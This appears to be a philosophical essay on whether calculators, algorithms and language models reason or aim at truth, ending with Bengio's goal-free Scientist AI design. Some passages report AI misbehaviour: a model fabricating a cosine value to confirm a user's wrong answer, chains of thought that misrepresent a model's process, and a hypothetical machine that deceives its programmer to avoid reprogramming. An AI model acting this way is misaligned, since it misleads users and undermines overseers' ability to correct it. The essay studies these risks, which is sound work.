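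The man on the bus doesn't care what the factors of 391 are, but he presumably cares whether he is on the right bus and whether he can pay his rent. If a thinker only has to be someone to whom being right or wrong matters, he qualifies. Smith's requirement is about a person's lasting concerns, whereas McHugh and Way's is about the aim of a particular episode of thought. A device that carefully corrected its own sums might meet something like McHugh and Way's requirement while caring about nothing.

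### Borrowed purposes

One argument against machine reasoning is that any purpose in a calculation belongs to the person who designed or uses the machine. When a shopper uses a calculator to find the price of 17 chairs, only the shopper wants to know the answer. So if anybody is reasoning, it is the shopper.

Block says something similar about his conversation machine. If it prints a clever pun, the cleverness belongs to the programmer who thought of it. But Block denies that this holds for every machine. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did a great deal to produce it.

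The calculator falls between these two cases. Its designer may never have thought about 17 times 23, so the calculator isn't repeating her answer. She supplied the method and the shopper supplied the purpose, but neither did the multiplication. Work can be done for someone else's purpose without that person doing it. An accountant who works out a client's tax does so for the client's purposes, but the accountant still does the reasoning.

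McHugh and Way could answer that the accountant has made the purpose her own, since she checks her figures and would be unhappy to find a mistake. This is a good answer, but it gives up the idea that a purpose's origin can disqualify it, because the test is now whether the purpose regulates the work.

Dennett imagines someone who wants to sleep until the 25th century and builds a robot to carry the sleeper's capsule, find energy and avoid danger for four hundred years. Since nobody can foresee what the robot will face, it has to form its own plans. If its goals aren't really its own because the sleeper built it for the sleeper's benefit, then perhaps ours aren't either, since natural selection shaped us to pass on our genes. One can reply that genes don't want anything, so our goals can't derive from theirs. But that reply makes a goal's history look less important than what the goal does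 now.

Dennett's discussion of thermostats suggests that it matters how closely a system's abilities tie it to a particular task or subject. The device that controls a boiler could, without any internal change, control the water level in a tank if someone attached it to different equipment. Dennett then imagines a version that can see people shivering, work out from a map that Winnipeg is cold in December, and shop around for fuel. The more it can do, the harder it becomes to use it for anything but heating. A calculator is like the simple thermostat, because its circuits do the same thing whether 17 times 23 is the price of 17 chairs at £23 each or the number of eggs in 17 trays of 23. A pupil who knows what the numbers stand for might notice that £23 is a strange price for an egg.

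### Mistakes and malfunctions

Suppose a faulty calculator and a careless pupil give the same wrong answer to a sum. The pupil has made a mistake, but the calculator has malfunctioned. Some people conclude that only the pupil was reasoning. They argue that a reasoner must be able to make mistakes, and that nothing can make a mistake unless it is trying to get things right.

The first half of this argument has some merit. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, which discusses Haugeland's work, points out that our sense that objects are independent of us seems to depend on our ability to misidentify them. The calculator's standard of correctness also does depend on other people. Dennett gives the example of an American vending machine that accepts quarters. Panama has a coin of the same size, weight and material. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is an error. If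 a drinks company in Panama chooses the same machine to detect Panamanian coins, accepting one is a success, although nothing inside the machine has changed. But the pupil's 397 is wrong whatever anyone wants to use it for.

But she is mistaken because she believes that 17 times 23 is 397, when it is 391. Being mistaken requires a belief that can be false, but it may not require an aim. If the man on the bus had subtracted badly and concluded that 23 times 17 is 381, he would have been mistaken too, though he wasn't trying to find anything out. So the argument may show that the calculator lacks beliefs, but it doesn't show that reasoning needs an aim.

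The contrast also leaves out a third kind of wrong answer. On many cheap calculators, dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying the result by 3 gives 0.9999999. That answer is wrong, but the calculator hasn't malfunctioned, because it is working as its designer intended. A person who sees the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal also errs without malfunctioning. People malfunction too, as when a tired pupil works out 391 but writes 397. We can't tell whether a system reasons just from the word we would use for its errors.

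### Can a system be reliable without an aim?

On another argument, any system that finds right answers reliably enough to be interesting already aims at them, so the question in this section's title would have no interesting cases. The first premise is that a system can give right answers to a wide variety of problems only if it is sensitive to the truth. The second is the dispositional account, on which aiming at truth is just a kind of sensitivity to it.

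A system's answers can be sensitive to the truth even if its method isn't. When a calculator is given a different sum, it produces a different answer that is also right, but it would go on in the same way if a faulty chip made its answers wrong. The dispositional account requires the method to change when it leads to falsehoods, as when a person stops relying on Joe's word because she finds out that he is a liar. But a good fixed method never needs correcting. If the British Museum algorithm starts from true axioms and its rules preserve truth, every line it prints will be true. So a system can be perfectly reliable without an aim, as long as its designers foresaw the kind of problem it would face.

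The argument is stronger for problems that nobody foresaw. Mitchell recalls a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Any fixed method will eventually fail on unforeseen problems, and a system that can't notice its failures will keep failing. A longer table couldn't help, because somebody would have to know in advance what to put in it.

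Natural selection is a partial counterexample. It has produced organisms that can survive cold, predators and new drugs, though no one planned for any of these. It does this by producing enormous numbers of variants, most of which fail. But it isn't very reliable. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and a particular dish of bacteria may die.

This argument faces a further difficulty. On McHugh and Way's account, as Hlobil sets it out, to aim at a result is to have a disposition that a higher-order disposition adjusts so that it produces that result more often. In a population of bacteria, the typical cell's response to the drug changes over the generations in ways that make survival more likely. If we can treat the population as a single system, it seems to fit this account and so to aim at survival. McHugh and Way avoid this by considering only the conscious thought of persons.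 But then sensitivity isn't enough for an aim, and we can no longer argue that every reliable system must have one.

### Verdicts and disagreements

In the table below, "yes" means that, on that column's view, the system reasons. Dennett's criterion concerns beliefs and goals, so his column rests on the assumption that a system with both can reason. Most verdicts come from applying a view to a case that its defenders may not have considered.

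| System | Aim view (McHugh and Way) | Processing view | Dennett | Haugeland and Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's table of conversations | No. Nothing regulates the search except matching. | No. No reply follows from another. | Yes, judging by behaviour alone, but nobody could build it. | No. Nothing matters to it. |
| Pocket calculator | No. It has a function but no aim. | Perhaps. It does the sum, but may have no thoughts. | No. Knowing what it is for is enough to predict it. | No. It only reckons. |
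| British Museum algorithm | No. The theorem only tells it when to stop. | Yes, if its steps need not connect beliefs. | No. Its rules are enough to predict it. | No. It only reckons. |
| Natural selection | No. It isn't a person's conscious thought. | No. It has no premises. | Hardly. It has no foresight. | No. Nothing matters to it. |

The disagreement about the British Museum algorithm is mostly about the word "reasoning". McHugh and Way and a defender of the processing view could agree about every step it takes, every line it prints and that it never revises its rules. They would also make the same predictions about it. The same is true of the calculator, except for whether its states represent numbers for it or only for us. Block and Dennett also agree about how the table of conversations works, and would disagree only about whether it could count as having beliefs.

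Other disagreements are about facts. Engineers can find out whether a system that never corrects its methods can cope with unforeseen problems, and anyone can test whether treating a chess computer as if it wanted to win predicts its moves better than other practical methods. Smith and Dennett's disagreement is harder to test. Smith thinks it is a further question whether winning matters to the computer, while Dennett thinks that once we know how well the intentional stance works, there is no further fact about whether the computer has goals.

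If the dispute is only over the word "reason", usage won't settle much. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by polling people on how they use the words. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* expresses hesitation about using "rationality" for Smith's broader notion and favors keeping a word for formal, systematic thinking. With a word for each, people could agree that the British Museum algorithm does one and not the other.

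Levy would object that reasoning may be a natural kind, in which case a definition of it can be wrong. To include an aim in that kind, one would have to show that it explains how reasoners behave. An aim explains why the pupil goes back to her sum when she notices that 397 ends in the wrong digit, but it doesn't explain the order of the algorithm's lines.

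## Do language models aim at the answers they reach?

A language model asked to multiply 17 by 23 may write 397, then write that the product must end in 1 because 7 times 3 does, and finish with 391. The pupil did much the same when her aim led her to go back and look for her slip. But the model has learned from a lot of text in which people correct themselves, so it might produce the words of a correction without having detected an error. To tell whether an aim regulates what the model writes, we need to know how it learned to write this way and what happens inside it as it writes.

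### Learning to predict text

A language model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The input is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each token that could come next. After "To be or not to", for example, the model might give "be" the highest probability (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To produce a whole answer, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

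In the first stage of training, developers run the model on trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next, and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable. If a web page contains "17 × 23 = 391", the algorithm makes 391 a little more probable after "17 × 23 =".

Pretraining gives the model the function of predicting text, which isn't the same as getting things right. If a pupil's homework contains the error "17 × 23 = 397", this training rewards the model for predicting 397.

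A language model trained to predict text may be able to do other things too. A model that can multiply will predict correct arithmetic better than one that can't, so training on prediction could produce an ability to multiply. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model can only predict text from the fact that it was trained to do so. This inference treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

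*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data, so it got all of those right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method that also worked on new sums, and it then lost what it had memorised. Nobody had programmed the general method in, though the training penalised large weights, which favoured that method over memorising.

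### Learning from right answers

After the first stage of training, a model can continue a text but can't reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it on sample conversations, and then on people's rankings of its answers. People rank helpful, honest and harmless answers higher, but they sometimes prefer a false answer to a true one, and the model learns from that too.

Developers of what they call reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, add training on problems whose answers a program can check. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe this as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, and the program tests the answer or some of the steps, for example by running code. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

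Most of what the model writes in such an attempt is its chain of thought, the text that comes before the answer. Researchers found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models learn in training to write out their reasoning without being prompted to.

Writing out steps can help a language model by giving it more computation, apart from any benefit from the steps' content. The model's fixed number of layers limits the computation it can do per token, and some problems need more sequential computation than that allows. A chain of thought lets the model run many times on the same problem, using its earlier output as input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that this enables it to solve a larger class of problems. A pupil who writes down 340 and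 51 before adding them benefits in a similar way.

### What training could supply

Training by reward gives the model the function of producing right answers, at least to problems that a program can check. By that standard, the wrong answer 397 is a failure, even if the model had earlier learned to predict it from a student's homework.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that even a model trained mainly on human text aims at truth. Most people who wrote the text were trying to say something true, so the text is largely true, and training on it produces a model that writes largely true things. They compare training to evolution. The heart aims to circulate blood because selection kept the features that did this well, and training likewise keeps the weights that score well. In their view, it would be unacceptably anthropocentric to accept that evolution can create aims but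 deny that training can.

This is a good argument that a model can have a function nobody designed in detail. But they use the philosopher Karen Neander's definition of function, and a thing can have a function without trying to fulfil it. A heart doesn't try to circulate blood the way the pupil tries to find a product. The comparison also fits truth less well than they suggest, because the first stage of training selects weights for predicting what people wrote, true or not. Training on checked answers comes closer to selecting for truth, but it still leaves open whether the model has an aim or only a function.

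A disposition to respond to mistakes would be more like an aim. Hlobil's version of the dispositional account requires a higher-order disposition that improves the system's own methods. The training algorithm adjusts the model in this way, but it isn't part of the model, and it stops running before people use the model with its weights fixed.

Training may leave a model with a habit of checking. If the model reaches the right answer more often when it checks the last digit, training will make such checks more common, even though nobody asked for them. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that a model can learn from examples or corrections within a conversation, without a change to its weights. So a trained model could reject a conclusion, or stop relying on Joe, in response to what it has just read.

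Training can't guarantee that a language model aims at the answers it reaches. Rewarding right answers strengthens whatever produced them, including a fixed method that never checks anything. We therefore have to look at what trained models do.

### What the results show

Reasoning models now solve very hard problems. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, recounts how such models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 mathematical problems. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem. Mathematicians had worked for decades on this problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

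Language models' success on unsolved problems largely answers the practical question about their ability, whatever their aims turn out to be. It also rules out the idea that they work like Block's table of conversations, since nobody could have put the solution to an unsolved problem in a table. Their success is also some evidence of self-correction, because a fixed method tends to fail on problems its designers didn't foresee.

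The self-correction may come from outside the model, though. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, points out that ordinary software often guides and checks what a model produces. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without such help. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of that chain of thought, which two human experts made with another model's help, so outsiders can't examine the original.

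Models have also failed at surprisingly easy tasks. Some that solved advanced mathematics problems gave wrong answers to variations of trick questions, such as which is heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles above a certain complexity. Bubeck blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

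A failure of this kind is weak evidence that a model has no aim. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, consider models that miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Such a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters, so its mistake is more like the result of poor eyesight than of bad reasoning. People also make mistakes about what follows from a premise about playing cards, even when they want to work it out.

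### Choosing the rhyme first

Better evidence about aims comes from inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified patterns of activity that represent particular words or ideas, then strengthened or suppressed these patterns to see what changed.

In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Its second line ended with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found the pattern for "rabbit" already active before the model had written the first word of that line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end to look for a rhyme. When they suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they put in a pattern for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

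The rhyme therefore worked as a target, because it explained the choice of earlier words as well as where the line stopped. The theorem to be proved likewise explained the steps the Logic Theorist took, but for the British Museum algorithm it explained only where the search stopped. The rhyme result is good evidence that a model trained to predict one token at a time can work towards an outcome several words away. Millière and Buckner mention similar evidence of looking ahead in a network trained on chess and in language models that play text-based games.

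A rhyme isn't true or false, so this experiment is evidence about goals in general, not about aiming at truth. In another experiment, which bears more directly on truth, the same researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that the person asking had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and confirmed that the answer was 4.

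The model could not calculate the cosine, which is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. Inside the model, the figure of 0.8 depended on the suggested answer. The model had in effect divided 4 by 5 to find what the cosine would have to be, then presented the steps in the usual order. It reasoned backward from a desired conclusion, but it made up a premise that would yield that conclusion instead of looking for a true one.

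A case like this can separate a response to truth from a response to users' approval, and here the model responded to approval. The father who wanted his son to be innocent at least had to find real faults in the witness, whereas nothing seems to have limited what the model could write for the cosine. But this was only one model, and it couldn't do the calculation. A person who can't work something out may also defer to somebody who claims to have done so, though an honest person would not invent the working.

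### Do the written steps do any work?

The invented cosine shows that a chain of thought can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages a model to describe its own workings accurately. When the reward depends only on the answer, an accurate account and an invented one earn the same reward as long as both reach 391.

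In 2025, Kambhampati's group tested whether the steps need to make sense at all. They trained small networks to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a maze, a record of a search program's steps in solving it, and the solution. For some networks, they replaced the correct records with records from different mazes. The networks trained on these irrelevant steps found paths about as well as the others. Millière and Buckner report that such training can even improve performance. Networks trained only on correct records sometimes wrote invalid steps and still gave a correct solution.

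A 2024 experiment at New York University similarly showed that strings of dots could work about as well as a readable chain of thought. This is less surprising if part of the benefit of a chain of thought comes from running the model more times before it answers, since dots also add runs.

Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied larger models that anyone can download and found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in a chain of thought had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps hardly harmed the models' performance.

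Kambhampati thinks the intermediate steps are like words a person mumbles to jog her memory. On his hypothesis, a model mostly retrieves something close to its training data, and the intermediate text makes it more likely to retrieve the right thing, almost regardless of what the text means.

This may be true of his mazes, but the other evidence supports only a weaker claim. If 30 to 60 per cent of the steps have little effect, the other 40 to 70 per cent have more. A pupil's rough work also contains lines she could have left out, such as a second check of a sum that was right the first time. A network trained on irrelevant steps may learn to ignore their meaning, while one trained on sensible steps may come to rely on it. The maze experiment shows that a model can get right answers without meaningful steps, but it doesn't show that the steps have no effect in every model.

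These findings bear mainly on whether the chain of thought is the model's reasoning or a record of it. They count against treating the words "wait, that must end in 1" as proof that the model has noticed a mistake. They don't rule out reasoning, which could take place in the network's internal activity. Siegel's customer in the post office likewise can't say why the clerk struck her as kind, and she might well give the wrong reasons if she tried.

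They also provide little evidence about whether the model has an aim. The networks in the maze experiment may have worked towards the exit by a process that their written steps didn't describe, or they may have had no target. A more direct test is to plant a mistake in the chain of thought and see whether the model goes back to correct it when the mistake would change the answer. If it does so across many kinds of problem, and in different words each time, its behaviour begins to look like the pupil's.

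### A mouse that may want cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses an attempt by MacDermott and colleagues to measure how far a system pursues a goal. To apply the measure to a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese, the researcher assumes that the mouse is trying to reach the cheese, works out which turns would be best for that, and checks how well this predicts the turns the mouse takes. The mouse's goal-directedness is highest if it always takes the single best turn and lowest if it turns at random.

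A mouse with no sense of smell might want the cheese very much and still take wrong turns, so its failure to find the cheese doesn't show that it lacks the goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) separate a model's ability from its goal-directedness. They test the model on the parts of a task, calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully, and compare this with its actual performance. Suppose a pupil can multiply by a single digit and add two numbers correctly nearly every time, but gets most long multiplications wrong. She makes too few mistakes in the individual steps to explain this, so she probably isn't using her abilities fully.

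Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that involved gathering information, making an effort and carrying out a plan. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. How fully each model used them was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouragement in the instructions changed this only moderately. The consistency suggests that the measure reflects a property of the model and not just the difficulty of the task.

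Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections are technical. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so nothing distinguishes a mouse that wanders at random from one that is looking for cheese. The same is true if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They accept that researchers could deal with such problems, and that Everitt and colleagues' method might help.

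It is harder to say which goal a system has. The mouse would make the same turns in the maze whether it wanted this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Looking inside the system doesn't obviously reveal its goal either. Xu and Rivera trained a program to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, using examples of networks they considered goal-directed and networks they didn't. But Rajcic and Søgaard think this method also has trouble distinguishing a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a more specific version, such as winning it within a certain time. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal description fits a system.

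The difficulty applies to language models, because a model that gives the right product may be aiming at the right product, at the answer the checking program will accept, or at the answer the user expects. In most of its training these are the same, but experiments can separate some of them, as the false hint about the cosine separated the right answer from the expected one. The difficulty also arises with people. The pupil may want the product of 17 and 23, or whatever her teacher will mark as correct, and she may never have been in a situation where the two differ. We usually conclude that she has an aim, but that it is less definite than our descriptions of it.

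Everitt's measure tests whether a model uses its abilities to complete a task it is given, which is a different matter from McHugh and Way's claim. A model asked to write a convincing falsehood could score highly by working hard at it. So a high score supports the view that the model has a goal during the task, but does not show that its inferences aim at truth.

### Imitating a reasoner

Kempt and Lavie hold that models reason by simulating reasoning. In their view, a model imitates a person thinking aloud, tries different paths, finds some of its own mistakes and improves on its first attempt, without needing to understand the concepts as a person does. This view has some merit, because imitating a process can sometimes amount to carrying it out. Simulating a storm doesn't produce rain, but a student who imitates her teacher's way of multiplying and gets every step right has multiplied.

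But the comparison works only if the imitated steps lead to the answer. If a student copied her teacher's gestures at the board but got the answer some other way, she would not have multiplied by imitation. The experiments on irrelevant and idle steps therefore count more against Kempt and Lavie's proposal than against the other philosophical readings, because their proposal gives the written text a large part in the reasoning. Evidence that a model's written corrections change its answers would support their proposal.

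Millière and Buckner think that whether language models reason depends on how demanding an account of reasoning one accepts. If reasoning means changing one's mind for what one takes to be good reasons, then a system without beliefs can't reason, however well it solves problems. They think the case that models reason is weak on such accounts. Less demanding accounts require only that steps between representations follow general rules, whatever the representations are about.

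There is evidence from inside networks that they meet the less demanding accounts of reasoning. One group trained a network on short programs in which one variable takes its value from another. If a is 5, b is a and c is b, the network has to give 5 as the value of c. Early in training it used shortcuts that worked only in some cases, but by the end it followed the chain from one variable to the next, whatever the letters and numbers were. This resembles a bare inferential transition, although nobody knows whether the network's internal states have the sentence-like structure that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require.

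In a model trained on ordinary text, researchers have found a part that handles arguments of a given form in the same way whatever they are about. But the model's knowledge of the world can override this part when the conclusion is unbelievable. People are also swayed by whether a conclusion is believable, so this doesn't show that models don't reason. None of these findings depends on the model having an aim. Someone who thinks that inference needs only the right kind of rule can use them to argue that a model reasons, while denying that it aims at anything.

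### One desire or many?

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, interprets models charitably by adopting Dennett's intentional stance. When he asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac, it answered that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, that he wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that a reader called Sally who wanted to visit the town where her favourite author was married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without supposing that the model believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and by this standard it has millions of beliefs.

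Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires to models. People tell each other things because they need each other's help, but a model has no needs, so he sees no reason to think that it wants to inform or advise anyone. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we can predict by supposing only that it wants to play chess. A model, he says, wants only to play the "chat game", in which the player must give replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation, which means informative, true, relevant and clear.

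Frankish argues that attributing to a language model the desire to predict the next word, as its first stage of training might suggest, would be useless for predicting what it does. We would also need to attribute to it enormously detailed beliefs about sequences of words, whereas a few beliefs about Balzac and conversation are enough to predict roughly what it will say.

On this reading, the model aims at true answers, but only because truth is one of the rules of its game. A user can change the rule by asking for a story. This reading fits the evidence fairly well, including the invented cosine, since agreeing with people is also a common way to cooperate. It differs from McHugh and Way's view that a reasoner who stopped trying to get things right would no longer be reasoning.

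Frankish's case for a single desire depends on how little the models of the time could do. He accepts that people have many desires, since what they say is only a small part of what they do. Developers have since connected models to web browsers, file systems and other tools. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large task into smaller ones, write programs across many files, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. The agent goes back to its program after a failed test, much as the pupil goes back to her sum after seeing the wrong last digit. If talk of desires is justified because it helps predict behaviour, as Frankish assumes, it is now useful to say that such an agent wants the program to work.

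Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world. In one experiment, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, from which a simple program could read the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a representation counts as a belief or a desire only if it also guides action in a stable way. An AI agent's goals come from the user's instructions, it usually begins each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from different stages of training.

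The source of the instructions matters least here, as with the accountant and her client. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal. A model that gives up its target when a question is reworded may never have been pursuing it. The best evidence would come from giving a model the same task in many wordings and checking whether it keeps working towards the same result.

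Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to reconcile the instability with real goals. The first is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour. The false hint about the cosine fits this suggestion, but models often tell users they are wrong, which a model that wanted only to please would have little reason to do. The second is that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. In that case, a model working out 17 times 23 may have the same aim as the pupil for as long as the conversation lasts, but not the pupil's further aims, such as passing an exam or having a career.

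## Could a highly capable reasoner have no goals of its own?

The pupil who works out 17 times 23 has an aim that lasts for two minutes and goals that last for years. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a machine that reasons far better than she does but has no lasting goals. He wants to leave them out because almost any goal about the world would give a very capable machine reason to resist shutdown and gain power, both of which would help it achieve the goal.

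Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use the name Scientist AI for a highly capable reasoner with no goals of its own. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The world model might give a probability of 70 per cent to the theory that the drug relaxes blood vessels, and 30 per cent to the theory that it does nothing and the trial result was a fluke. The probability that the patient's pressure will fall is 90 per cent under the first theory and 20 per cent under the second, because blood pressure sometimes falls anyway. The inference machine weights these figures by the probability of each theory and answers 69 per cent (0.7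 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). The calculation is the same whether or not anybody wants the pressure to fall, and the doctor decides what to do with the answer.

Bengio and his colleagues want the system to help scientists with research and to check actions that other AI systems propose. To check those actions, it has to predict what liars and power-seekers will do, but the researchers see no reason why it would have to lie or seek power itself.

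### Keeping goals out of the training

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues revised the design in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the main component a Predictor. A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might be relevant to a question, such as a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true.

They think that today's systems pick up unintended goals in two ways, one of which is by imitating people. A language model trained on the sentence "I don't want to die" learns to write such sentences, and may learn to act accordingly. The Predictor's training data would instead record that a certain person wrote the sentence on a certain date, and the Predictor would have to explain that fact. Users could then ask whether a claim is true, and not just what somebody would write next. This also helps with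 a problem that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. A text predictor with no goals may have to predict what another AI system would write, and that system may have goals.

The other way is through rewards for the effects of an answer, such as a user's approval. Bengio and colleagues rule these out. Training may penalise the Predictor for being wrong about the future, but never for the effects of its predictions.

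Rewarding accuracy alone is not enough to achieve this. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives an example in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. Some investors secretly watch a system's forecasts of share prices. When it forecasts a rise, they buy, and the price rises. When it forecasts a fall, they do nothing. The forecasts of rises come true more often, so the system gradually stops forecasting falls. Nobody intended this, and the system was only learning from its errors. Byrnes suggests telling the system what the investors did, so that it can learn the real reason for the rise. Bengio and colleagues train each Predictor on a fixed set of data, and add the results of its forecasts only for a later training run.

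Even a perfectly accurate predictor can sometimes influence the outcomes it predicts. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The chance that it goes up is whatever the predictor forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor that favoured the number 5 could forecast 75 per cent whenever the number was below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. This would keep the number hovering around 5 while every forecast remained accurate.

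Bengio and colleagues therefore want training to be neutral between futures that are equally likely beforehand. If a fully neutral predictor pushes the number up when it is at 3, it must push it down just as hard when it is at −3. A neutral predictor can't steer towards 5, because that means pushing up in both places. But it can steer towards 0, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because that means pushing down at 3 and up at −3. So neutrality rules out many hidden goals, but not all.

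They also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. For example, if at most one in a billion of the possible Predictors with about the same accuracy is dangerous, and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. They argue that the share is tiny, because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that training won't multiply it much, because nothing in training rewards the harm. The proof doesn't establish either claim, and anyone who thinks that learning to reason well produces goals will reject the second.

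The design is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues state what rewriting the data must achieve but give no complete algorithm for doing it. In September 2026, *AI Safety* (2026) still described Scientist AI as a set of design requirements.

### Which lemma to try next

Suppose somebody asks a machine to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. The machine might start with a lemma, a smaller result that helps prove the main one. One candidate is that the product of numbers that leave a remainder of 1 also leaves a remainder of 1, as 5 times 9 gives 45. Another is that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1, as 5 and 13 do.

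Both lemmas are true, but only the product lemma is much help. If we multiply together any finite list of primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, then multiply by 4 and subtract 1, the result also leaves a remainder of 3. For example, the list 3 and 7 gives 83. By the product lemma, the result's prime factors can't all leave a remainder of 1, so at least one leaves a remainder of 3. That factor can't be on the list, because no prime on the list divides the result. So every such list is incomplete.

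A long proof may involve hundreds of choices like this, and a machine that chose blindly would rarely finish. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016) makes a similar argument against "tool AI", which only supplies information and leaves every action to people. Gwern claims that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems", meaning problems of learning which actions bring rewards. Choosing what to compute next, which examples to learn from or which experiment to run is also an action. A machine that learns to make these choices well will be more intelligent than one that doesn't, so designers who remove all agency also remove some of the intelligence.

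Byrnes describes how a machine might make such choices in *The technical alignment problem*, part of a series on brain-like AI that he last revised in January 2026. One part of the machine proposes thoughts, and another scores each thought by how well it serves what the machine is motivated to do. The machine builds on thoughts that score well and discards those that score badly. The product lemma would score well if the machine were motivated to prove the theorem.

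In Byrnes's example, a machine motivated to cure cancer sees its programmer opening her laptop. It considers letting her reprogram it, but rejects the idea because it would then stop working on a cure. Next it considers tricking her and keeps that idea, having found a good deception by the same procedure it would use to find a good lemma.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his pessimism about averting an AI catastrophe (Alignment Newsletter, 2022), debated this question with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. Yudkowsky argued that solving hard problems requires a deep, general skill at finding ways to reach an outcome, and that training on hard problems will eventually produce it. Natural selection favored our ancestors for things like making tools and outwitting rivals, and the skill they gained also worked for moon landings, which selection had never favored.

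Together, these arguments make a strong case that reliable reasoning requires a goal. To find the product lemma reliably, a machine has to keep track of the theorem, estimate which thought will bring a proof closer, and try another when one fails. A machine that does all this has a goal, even if only to prove the theorem. Making it better at mathematics would make it better at pursuing that goal.

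### Letting the question choose

Defenders of Scientist AI can reply that a question is enough to guide the choice. Suppose the Predictor gives the machine a 95 per cent chance of proving the product lemma within an hour, and a 40 per cent chance of then proving the theorem within another hour. The chance of proving the theorem this way is then 38 per cent. For the lemma about primes that leave a remainder of 1, the figures might be 60 per cent and 2 per cent, which give 1.2 per cent. A line of ordinary code can pick the larger number. The Predictor has only answered questions about what is likely to happen, and anybody can read the code and see what it is for.

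Bengio and colleagues put a system's agency in code that people can inspect and that must pass safety checks. In their 2025 paper, they also propose using predictions to design scientific experiments, without training a system to seek rewards.

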